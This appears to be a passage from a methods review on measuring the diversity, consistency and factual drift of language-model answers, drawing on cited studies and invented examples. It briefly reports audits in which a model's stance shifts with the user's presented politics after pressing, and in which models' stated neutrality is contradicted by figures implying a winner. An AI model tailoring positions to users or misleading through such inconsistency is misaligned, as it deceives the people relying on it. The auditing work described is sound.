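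Personas increased diversity most in the interview format, where the model answers and then gets follow-up questions. Going from "None" to "Pro" raised the number of clusters by 82% in interviews but only 15% in a group discussion, probably because seeing each other's answers made the personas' answers more alike. Telling the personas to agree reduced the spread, but telling them to disagree didn't increase it.

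In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) asked small models which colour they associate with words such as "chalk", and which of two animals or politicians is more like a third. Before the question they placed either a persona, an unrelated text of the same length, or the unrelated text with its words scrambled. The unrelated and scrambled texts increased diversity more than the personas did. Some of the variety that a persona adds may therefore come from changing the prompt at all, and not from the person described. This may not hold for opinions on policy, which are very different from colour associations, but a researcher who tests personas could easily include an irrelevant sentence as a control.

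In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, personas still increased the diversity of ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Personas of ordinary people increased it more than personas of creative people, as they had with GPT-4o, but their advantage was smaller and disappeared for the first idea in each set.

### Rewording the prompt

A rise in embedding spread doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote their request for a metaphor in five ways, fixed in advance, and tried each on the same 15 models and 12 topics as before. They asked for a "creative" metaphor in one version, told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery in another, and in a third told it to work out what most models would say and then do something else.

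All five raised the spread on most measures. The poet version raised *effective rank* the most, from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled answers. Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet version produced the shortest ones.

A language model then labelled the main idea of each answer:

| Measure | Original prompt | Strongest rewordings |
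|---|---|---|
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.97–3.99 |
| Share of the most common idea, among answers with a clear idea | 48% | 34–35% |
| Answers the labeller couldn't classify | 20% | 39–45% |

The effective rank almost tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose by only a fifth, which wasn't statistically significant. The smallest p-value was 0.39, which a paired sign test gives when a measure rises on eight of 12 topics and falls on four. The measure would have had to rise on at least ten topics to pass the usual 5% threshold, so the test could easily have missed a modest increase.

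The unclassifiable answers make the result harder to interpret. They could contain new ideas that fit no category, or startling imagery with little meaning, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality. The firmest conclusion is that the rewordings made the most common idea less dominant, at least among the answers with a clear idea. Much of the remaining increase in spread may come from differences in vocabulary and style.

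### Asking for several answers at once

Letting the model see its earlier answers works better than asking it to be original. *NoveltyBench* tested four ways of getting eight answers from three models. Paraphrasing the prompt and using a system prompt that called the model "a producer of unique answers" each helped only a little. When each model could see its earlier answers and was asked for a different one each time, all three roughly matched the eight human writers in diversity. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro also exceeded the writers' utility score, so the extra answers were useful as well as different.

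*Verbalized sampling* gets several answers from a single request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ask the model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The software can then pick one at random according to the stated probabilities, so the user still sees a single answer (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The idea is that asking for a distribution makes the model include jokes other than the most typical one, which it would give if asked for only one.

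Zhang and colleagues report that in creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. On open-ended questions with many correct answers, it also gave more of the correct answers than the baselines did, not just more varied wording, and about the same proportion of its answers were correct.

Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling probably comes from asking for a list of answers instead of one, and asking for probabilities may not help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 93% when asked for a plain list and 87% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92% and 94%.

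A fair test therefore has to compare verbalized sampling with both repeated single requests and a plain list of the same length. The stated probabilities also can't replace measured shares. If a model lists "no ban" with a probability of 0.2, a researcher still has to draw separate answers to find out how often users who ask the car question would get that answer.

### Choosing a varied subset

Another approach leaves the prompt alone, generates many answers, and shows the user a few that differ. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) does this with a *determinantal point process*, a rule that favours sets whose members are good individually and unlike each other. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to

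(product of the answers' quality scores) × (squared volume spanned by their embeddings)

Answers whose vectors point in nearly the same direction span almost no volume. For two answers of equal quality with cosine similarity c, the pair's weight is the squared volume, 1 − c². Two phased-ban answers with a similarity of 0.95 get a weight of 0.10, while a phased ban and a charge with a similarity of 0.70 get 0.51. The rule is therefore about five times as likely to choose the second pair.

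The method, PoolDPP, works in three steps:

1. Draw a pool of several hundred answers from the model.
2. Score each answer's quality by the probability the model gives it, and use a setting to control how much quality counts.
3. Choose a set of fixed size, either at random under the rule or by adding one answer at a time to make the volume as large as possible.

On 50 open-ended prompts, the second way of choosing made sets of ten much more spread out with almost no loss in quality. But the score for spread used the same kind of embeddings that the method had optimized, so it was bound to rise. Quality was also measured only by how probable the text was under the model.

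A test with ambiguous database questions is more informative, because the researchers could run each generated query and check which reading of the question it answered. For example, a request for employees with managers in the New York office could mean that the managers work there or that the employees do. PoolDPP balanced covering the valid readings with avoiding wrong queries better than ordinary sampling or a simple clustering method did. However, pools of 200 queries contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average, and the chosen sets of three queries recovered only about half of those.

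The drawback was clearest in school mathematics. When the researchers selected almost entirely for variety, the share of correct solutions fell from 68% to 50%, although the chance that at least one of ten was correct barely changed (92.5% and 91.5%). Wrong solutions are often unusual, so a rule that favors unusual answers will pick more wrong ones.

Selection keeps common viewpoints from crowding out the rest, but it can't add a viewpoint that the model never produced, and the user has to pay for hundreds of answers to see a few. In a study of viewpoints, the researcher has already sorted the answers, so taking one good answer from each cluster would achieve the same result. The selected set doesn't show how common each viewpoint is, so the researcher should calculate top share and the effective number from the full pool.

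### Why post-training narrows the answers

Much of the narrowing seems to happen after a model has learned to predict text. A *base model* has had only this first stage of training. In *post-training*, developers turn it into an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers, training it to prefer the better of two answers, and then rewarding good outputs through reinforcement learning.

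Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 7 billion parameters. In most pairs, both models had been fine-tuned, but only one had also been trained on human or AI preferences. The preference-trained models generally gave less varied answers, with some exceptions in the Gemma pair. In the colour task, no model's answers were as varied as people's.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could follow the loss stage by stage, because the developers of Olmo 3 publish the model after each one. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the mean distance between them, as a percentage of the base model's:

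| Version of Olmo 3 | Examples | Preferences | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | only stage | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it learned from examples written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from that less diverse model but learned from examples from a wider range of sources, and it typically regained about 40% of the lost diversity. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter, as well as the training method. Switching off the Think version's reasoning didn't restore its diversity.

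In the same data, wording was a poor guide to diversity of meaning. On story prompts, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think version, while the distance between meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge preferred the Think version's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons, probably because its training included no reward for good stories.

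Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a real narrowing, but on a coding test only 38% remained. All these results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and the size of each effect may differ in other models.

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this narrowing. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to *typicality bias*. People who compare two answers tend to prefer the more familiar text, so a model trained on their choices learns to write typical answers. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues point to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. They found that these markers restrict what the model produces, even at high temperatures. Both explanations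 could be true, and neither study shows how much of the narrowing its own mechanism accounts for.

An overall diversity score doesn't show whether post-training removed nonsense or a serious position. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) therefore tracked individual topics in *Narrowing the Horizon*. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for the best solution to climate change, wording the question 64 ways and collecting 50 answers to each wording. They then sorted the keywords into 48 topics. After post-training, renewable energy became much more common, while nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining became more common, while reform of landlordship and pensions became less common.

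Larger post-trained models gave even less varied answers. Peter and colleagues say renewable energy was almost 45 times more likely to appear in these models' answers than in the base models', but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, multiplying the odds by 45 would raise the share to about 83%, roughly an eightfold increase. The prompts also asked for one sentence, which leaves little room for a second solution.

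Four of the latest fast, low-cost models as of early 2026, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing much more often. Asking them to brainstorm first brought back some of the missing topics, though social and economic change stayed rare and clean transport became less common. ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for climate questions, covered the widest range of topics.

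## Judging how consistent the model is

Consistency is the share of answer pairs that agree, or *pair agreement*, and a researcher can calculate it directly from the cluster sizes:

pair agreement = Σ xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where xᵢ is the number of answers in cluster i and n is the total. For the car-ban answers, (13 × 12 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (20 × 19) gives the same 43% as counting the pairs. The two viewpoints with one answer each add nothing, since a single answer can't form a pair.

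Squaring the shares and adding them up gives 0.46, which is slightly too high because it counts each answer as agreeing with itself. The error is larger for smaller samples. Five answers with five different viewpoints would score 0.20, even though no two agree.

Consistency is only 43%, even though 65% of the answers recommend a phased ban, because it measures the share of pairs that agree. The chance that both answers in a pair recommend the phased ban is 13/20 × 12/19, or 41%, and pairs within the smaller clusters add the other two points. Even if 18 of the 20 answers shared a viewpoint, only about 81% of pairs would agree.

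*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines consistency differently, as the top share, which is the share of five runs that give the most common answer. If four of the five answers match, the top share is 80% and pair agreement is 60%.

Twenty answers also give an imprecise estimate. The standard error for the car-ban figure is about 0.12, so the true pair agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 66%.

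### Separating a real change from sampling variation

A researcher can repeat a question in three ways, and disagreement has different possible causes in each:

| Comparison | Possible causes of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same period | Random sampling |
| Reworded prompt, same period | Random sampling, wording |
| Same prompt, later date | Random sampling, a change in the model or the system around it, new search results |

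Random sampling is in every row, so the researcher has to measure it before blaming anything else. The way to do this is to compare agreement within sets of answers with agreement between them:

1. Pool the answers from all the sets and cluster them together without labels, as in a comparison of models.
2. Calculate pair agreement within each set.
3. Calculate agreement between two sets as Σ xᵢyᵢ / (nm), where xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers of answers in cluster i, and n and m are the sizes of the sets.
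4. Subtract the agreement between the sets from the average agreement within them.

Suppose a researcher asks the car question 20 times in each of three months, with these invented results:

| | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased ban | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Charge instead | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Full ban now | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No ban | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Let residents decide | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agreement within the month | 43.2% | 27.9% | 28.9% |
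| Agreement with September | | 35.5% | 22.5% |

Pairs of one September answer and one October answer agree 35.5% of the time. Average agreement within the two months is also 35.5%, so the gap is zero and the low agreement between months doesn't indicate a change of position. In the comparison with November, average agreement within the months is 36.1% and agreement between them is 22.5%, a gap of 13.6 percentage points. On average, the gap equals half the sum of the squared differences between the viewpoints' true shares in the two sets, so a model that hasn't changed has an expected gap of zero.

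The researcher tests whether chance could produce a gap of 13.6 points by pooling the 40 answers from September and November, splitting them at random into two sets of 20, and recalculating the gap. Only about 0.6% of all possible splits give a gap that large, so the model or its setup has probably changed.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, use this kind of reshuffling with cosine similarities instead of clusters. They reshuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because two scores that involve the same answer aren't independent. They also warn that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two distributions are identical. In the example, the phased ban's share of answers fell from 65% to 45% between September and October. That could be a real shift, but 20 answers a month are too few to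 tell.

If the study has several questions, the reshuffling should stay within each question. *Don't Change My View* (2025) does this to detect system prompt changes that shift a chatbot's ideology.

### Rewording the question

With enough answers, a test like this will detect differences too small to matter. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) points out that standard tests can flag a difference even when the rewording doesn't change the meaning, and proposes testing against rewordings the user considers harmless.

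In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the first result is little evidence of gender bias. When they used the same comparison to reanalyse an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only five of 120 tests remained significant. The method did find gender bias in a task that matched biographies to occupations, so it doesn't hide every effect. For the car question, a researcher who wants to know whether mentioning struggling shops changes the answer should also try several neutral rewordings.

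The comparison has to be made question by question, because opposite changes can cancel out in an average. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the answers to up to about 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

Early evidence on questions of value was mixed. According to *MillStone* (2025), Röttger and colleagues reported in 2024 that small changes in wording had large effects on models' political answers. Moore, Deshpande and Yang found more stability in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024). They put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o, and compared the answers across paraphrases, across related questions on a topic, across English, Chinese,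 German and Japanese, and between multiple-choice and open-ended versions.

The models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 people in the study, or more so. Consistency depended heavily on the topic. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and about 0.46 means a complete reversal, Llama 3 scored 0 for related questions about women's rights and about 0.4 for euthanasia. Some of the variation on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can object to it morally and still want it to be legal.

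Moore and colleagues also found that base models were mostly more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. This is compatible with the finding that post-training narrows the answers, because they measured consistency by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option under different prompts. A model that gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each under every paraphrase would be perfectly consistent on their measure, although two answers drawn from it would match only half the time. In the terms used above, their measure captures the gap between sets but does not capture disagreement within them.

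### Asking the same questions for 30 days

The most detailed recent evidence on change over time comes from ordinary chat apps. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations for the same judgements twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The configurations were Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each scored the long-term effect of 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 and the effect of 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5, and added a short comment on each. Every run used a new temporary chat, and the second run of the day immediately followed the first.

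Because the answers were scores, Vasilyev measured the average difference between them instead of pair agreement. For the presidential actions, the results were:

| Comparison | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Added when the runs are one day apart | 0.08–0.20 |
| Added between one day and 25 days apart, without Mistral | 0.06–0.14 |
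| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

The order of the actions probably explains most of the jump after a single day. Both runs on the same day listed the actions in the same order, and the order changed every day. A day of news should hardly affect a judgement about a law from 2010, yet the jump appeared for every chatbot. It also depended little on how far an action moved in the list, which suggests that the new order affects the answers as a whole. But order and date always changed together, so the study can't fully separate their effects. Using two different orders on the same day would have done so.

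After that jump, the judgements drifted slowly. Except for Mistral, waiting 25 days changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

Mistral's average difference rose from 0.67 for runs one day apart to about 1.0 for runs 25 days apart. Most of this rise came from the company moving the account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September, rather than from steady drift. At first, the main visible sign of the move was a renamed menu option. But the comments became three to four times longer, the average size of the scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5.

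A sudden step can look gradual because days that are further apart are more likely to fall on opposite sides of it. Here, only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the step, compared with half of the pairs ten days apart and all of those at least 16 days apart. Plotting the results by date shows the step clearly, so a study over time should include such a plot.

Vasilyev found two other changes. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later training cut-off date, wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested. On five days in the week before Opus 5.5 came out, Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores at both effort settings, then returned to normal. The cause is unknown.

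Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) found similar step changes in an earlier study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, which put over 12,000 questions to 12 models through programming interfaces almost daily for about four months. One step change in GPT-4o's answers matched a known update. Another, on 3 September 2024, affected several Claude and GPT models at once and has no known explanation. When models from competing companies change on the same day, it is worth checking the researchers' own software as well as the models.

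Vasilyev's results show that fairly complex judgements can be stable for a month. Two runs of the same Claude model on the same day disagreed less than 1% of the time on whether an action was good or bad. However, each set of items had only one English prompt, which tied each score to rough numbers of lives and shares of national income. Answers to an open question about car bans have much more room to vary.

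### Comparing a model with itself and with other models

Whether a model is consistent enough depends partly on what the researcher wants to compare it with. If two models' answers differ from each other no more than each model's own repeated answers do, the survey hasn't shown a difference between the models.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) makes this comparison for eight models from six companies. Its survey has 42 multiple-choice questions, each on one dimension of a worldview, such as whether human nature is good or where morality comes from. Each model took the survey ten times, with the answer options reshuffled for every question.

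On average, two runs of the same model gave different answers on 13% of the dimensions, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. Every model's runs differed less from each other than from other models' runs, but the rate of differing answers within a model ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The 22% includes the variation that each model shows by itself, so the gap of nine percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of switching models. A single run of the survey would therefore be a poor way to find out how DeepSeek differs from another model. The measure is strict, because some questions allow several choices and a difference in any of them counts as disagreement.

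### Whether stable answers show an opinion

If a model recommends a phased ban almost every time, there is a serious case for saying that this is its opinion. Lopez-Sola and colleagues define belief functionally, so that a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps to explain and predict what it does. This leaves open whether the model believes anything in the way a person does.

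Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested such predictions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models cases with an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways, including by requesting probabilities, decisions and bets. They used some of the answers to estimate the model's degree of belief as a single number, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Consistent answers across different tasks are much better evidence of a belief than repetition. But the study concerns beliefs about facts, and opinions about policy may not be equally coherent.

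*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) also measures more than whether a model repeats its answers. It calls a belief stable if the model still supports it when considering other claims that it doesn't reject. For example, a model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. Among beliefs that the models supported equally strongly, the less stable ones changed more when a user challenged them in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. This study was also about factual claims.

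Repeating one prompt provides none of this evidence. At a temperature near zero, almost any model will repeat itself, whatever the question. Models can also be consistent when giving opinions that clearly aren't theirs. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), models predicted how particular people would answer a survey. Over ten runs at a temperature of 0.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

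A model can also be consistent because it tends to give the same answer largely regardless of the question. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive vote and on 94% of those where yes was the conservative vote. Looking only at the first group would have made Grok seem conservative. Answers that change with the language are also hard to describe as a settled opinion, and the models' consistency across the four languages Barmettler tested ranged from 50% for Mistral to 98% for GPT-5.4.

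Training and company policy are another source of stable answers. If a model always says that car bans are a matter for local voters, it may be following a rule about controversial topics. In the study by Cen and colleagues, many models consistently refused to predict the winner of the 2024 election. But when asked how various groups of voters would answer exit polls, the same models gave figures that implied a winner, which changed from question to question.

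*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a similar case. Grok 3 took a position on abortion in at most 8% of its answers, both when first asked and when pushed once for an answer. After a second push, it took a position with 56% of users who had presented themselves as strongly liberal and 68% of those who had presented themselves as moderately liberal, higher shares than for other users. Asking only the first question would have made the model look consistently neutral.

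One reply is that a model's opinion can be real even if training produced it, since people's opinions also come from upbringing and social rules. This seems right for a position that the model maintains in many settings, but it is less convincing for neutrality that disappears when the user asks a second time.

The format of the question matters too. Most of the evidence for stable opinions, including the worldview survey and the referendum votes, comes from fixed-choice questions. These prevent a model from giving a conditional answer and can add biases, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites this tendency as a reason to collect free text as well. Moore and colleagues found that models were generally somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers than in multiple choice, though Llama 2 was an exception. A model may even lean towards agreement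 in one format and disagreement in the other, as Wright and colleagues saw with Llama 3.

Conversation can also change the answers. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages before giving it the survey. The model became more likely to choose moral relativism and less likely to choose mechanistic explanations of the world. People also change their minds in conversation, but these conversations had no set topic and involved no attempt to persuade.

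A researcher who wants to claim that a model favours a phased ban should check more than whether it repeats that answer to one prompt. The model should take the same position in free text under several neutral wordings and in other languages. The position should also predict what the model does in related tasks, such as choosing between two draft laws or advising a mayor, and the model should keep it when a user mildly disagrees. With only 20 answers to one prompt, the researcher can claim only that the model usually recommends a phased ban when asked in those words.

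## Finding facts that change from answer to answer

The 13 car-ban answers that recommend a phased ban can still show factual drift, by giving different figures for the same thing. Other researchers use the term "factual drift" differently. *SIFT* (2025) uses it for errors where a model misreads the question, such as overlooking a condition in a math problem. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) uses it for details a model invents when describing a video. The term "semantic drift" has also had various meanings, as *Know When To Stop* (2024) notes in its study of how models tend to state correct facts early in a text and incorrect ones later.

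*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) contains the closest match to the definition here. It measures how much the output varies when the same prompt is run repeatedly, but its measures compare wording. One divides the number of words two answers share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two 20-word sentences that differ only in a traffic figure would score 19/21, or 0.90, although they contradict each other, while a faithful paraphrase could score far lower.

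### Matching claims across answers

Because viewpoint clusters ignore the facts that answers cite, finding drift takes a second pass through the answers:

1. Split each answer into factual claims that make sense on their own. "Traffic there fell by 15%" becomes "Traffic in the city fell by 15% in the year after it closed its centre."
2. Write down the question that each claim answers, and group the claims that answer the same question.
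3. For each claim, mark every other answer as agreeing, silent or contradicting.
4. Count the marks within each viewpoint, then compare the viewpoints.

The second step groups claims by the question they answer, because grouping them by meaning would separate "15%" from "45%", which need to be compared.

In the invented example, six of the 13 phased-ban answers say how much traffic fell in the same city over the same year. Comparing each figure with the other 12 answers gives:

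| Figure | Answers that state it | Others that agree | Others that contradict it | Others that are silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 45% | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The seven answers that don't give the size of the change in traffic are cases of *omission*. Suppose that five of them don't mention traffic and two say only that it "fell". Those two agree with the answers that give an amount that traffic fell, so the direction and the size of the change should be separate claims.

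The measured rate of disagreement depends heavily on how the researcher treats omissions. Of the 78 pairs of phased-ban answers, 4 agree on the figure, 11 contradict each other, and 63 include at least one answer that gives no figure. Counting omissions as disagreement would put the rate at 95%, and counting them as agreement would put it at 14%. It is clearer to report that six of the 13 answers give a figure, and that 11 of the 15 pairs in which both answers give one (73%) contradict each other.

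*Rounding* can look like contradiction. The three answers in the first row might actually read "15%", "about 15%" and "14.8%". A sensible rule is that two figures agree if the more precise one rounds to the other. Strict mutual entailment would separate such figures, as it separated the full launch date from the year in the example from Farquhar and colleagues.

For claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, in which two statements match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This lets a rounded figure match a precise one, but it can also link incompatible claims through a vague one. For example, "about 15%" matches both "14.8%" and "15.3%", which contradict each other. The researcher should compare the precise figures with each other.

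Two claims *contradict* each other only if they are about the same thing. A 15% fall in all traffic and a 30% fall in private cars could both be true, as could different figures for different years. In the invented example, all six answers refer to the same traffic and the same period, so at least three of them are wrong.

The last step can reveal whether the facts change with the position:

| Viewpoint | Answers | Answers with a figure | Figures |
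|---|---|---|---|
| Phased ban | 13 | 6 | 15% (3), 30% (2), 45% (1) |
| Charge instead | 3 | 1 | 15% |
| Full ban now | 2 | 2 | 45% (2) |
| No ban | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Let residents decide | 1 | 0 | None |

In this table, both answers for an immediate ban cite a large fall, and the answer against any ban cites a small one. Three answers are too few to establish a pattern. But if a larger sample showed the same link, it would be more worrying than random drift, because readers would get figures that exaggerate the case for whatever their answer recommends.

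A language model can do the matching, but it is less reliable on subtle changes. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two models check whether rewriting complaints in the voices of different personas had changed any facts. Both models caught at least 98% of the changes the researchers made on purpose. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported a changed fact in 3.3% of the persona rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, and they agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

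Most reported changes concerned amounts, certainty, responsibility and events. Exact dollar amounts differed in only 0.3% of the rewrites and years in 1.0%. Ordinary software can compare numbers like these, so people should spend their time on the claims it can't compare.

### Semantic entropy as a warning of invented facts

*Semantic entropy* turns disagreement about a factual question into a single score. The method of Kuhn and colleagues has four steps:

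1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, using mutual entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
4. Calculate the Shannon entropy of these totals.

In one example, a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Merging the first two gives groups of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33, which better reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer.

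Some providers don't reveal probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues added a version that uses each group's share of the answers instead. It worked about as well. The six traffic figures fall into three groups with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which gives 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups.

A high score suggests that the model may be inventing the fact. If a model has learned a strong association between a question and one answer, it should give that answer nearly every time. If it hasn't, it may give a different plausible answer on each attempt. Farquhar and colleagues call these answers *confabulations* when they are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

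Kuhn and colleagues first tested the method on OPT, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. On trivia questions, ten answers to the same question had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 83% of the time, compared with 79% for counting the meanings and 50% for guessing. On questions about a supplied paragraph, semantic entropy achieved 77% and counting the meanings achieved 66%.

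Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test on 30 combinations of model and task, including biomedical questions and mathematics problems. Semantic entropy averaged 79%, compared with 69% for entropy without grouping and 70% for having the model judge its own answer. The models, which included Llama 2 and Falcon, are now several generations old.

Later work supports the general idea but shows similar or lower accuracy. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) found support for using consistency as a sign of correctness on eight datasets covering question answering, summarization and database queries. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested semantic entropy on two newer models and two sets of questions. It ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones 70% to 77% of the time.

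Entropy may not be the best summary of the groups. Entropy calculated from ten answers tends to be too low, and McCabe and colleagues found that estimates of the total number of meanings detected wrong answers better than their corrected entropy did.

### Checking the claims in a long answer

Semantic entropy works best when each answer makes one claim. If a model writes someone's biography twice, one version might cover the person's family and the other their career, so the two would differ without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim back into questions:

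1. Split the biography into factual claims.
2. Have a language model write six questions that each claim could answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy of the three new answers plus the original claim, and average it over the six questions.

They tested this procedure on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, 45 of which were false. The procedure detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the errors came from the second step, because some questions missed the point of the claim. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since checking a biography of about seven claims took nearly 130 extra answers.

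*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a simpler check that needs neither new questions nor an outside database. It draws 20 more answers to the original prompt, compares each sentence of the first answer with all 20, and averages the results. One version uses a small entailment model to score how strongly each new answer contradicts the sentence. Another uses a language model to check whether each new answer supports it.

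Neither version has a separate category for answers that don't mention a claim. The entailment version leaves out the "neutral" option, so even these answers get a contradiction score. The other version counts them as not supporting the claim. If it checked one of the phased-ban answers that give the figure as 15%, only two of the other 12 would count as support, even though only three contradict the figure. A true detail that the model rarely mentions could therefore look invented.

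Newer methods split sentences into claims, since one sentence can contain both a true and a false statement. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared several of these methods and found that they detected errors considerably better in claims than in whole sentences. Discarding the low-confidence claims and rebuilding the answers from the rest also made them more accurate, though deleting unusual claims may also remove true ones.

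That comparison included two main designs. The first splits only the first answer into claims and compares each claim with the other answers. For 20 claims and ten other answers, that takes 200 comparisons. The second splits all the answers, merges their claims and builds a network that links each claim to the answers that support it. The merged list was typically about three times as long, so the same case would take about 600 comparisons and 31 extra calls to a model. A study of drift needs something like the second design, because the first design can't find contradictions about facts that the first answer leaves out.

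*IUQ* (2026) also checks individual claims, using a language model for most steps. It used about 47% more tokens than an earlier network method. One stated limitation is that the checking model may itself introduce false statements, and these may go undetected. The study left out refusals, whereas Farquhar and colleagues treated a question as maximally uncertain if more than half of the answers contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not available".

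### Comparing the facts that different users receive

In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied whether models give different facts to different people. They asked 19 models for five facts, with sources, on each of 15 topics such as vaccines, tariffs and the job market. They repeated each request for 100 invented personas, whose descriptions included age, sex and occupation. They turned the responses into embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of personas.

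The models' average scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral to 0.91 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.87. Answers were least consistent about the job market (0.79) and most consistent about the leaders of the G7 countries (0.90). Banyas and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble with fast-changing subjects.

These scores are weak evidence about facts, because embedding similarity can't distinguish a contradiction from a different choice of true facts. The prompt asked for any five facts, so two users could receive ten true statements with no overlap. Two responses can also be very similar and still contradict each other. In Hoche and colleagues' test, answers altered to contain a wrong key fact were about as similar to the originals as Grok-3's answers were to each other. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also reports that human raters noticed differences between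 models that similarity metrics understated by a factor of up to 28.

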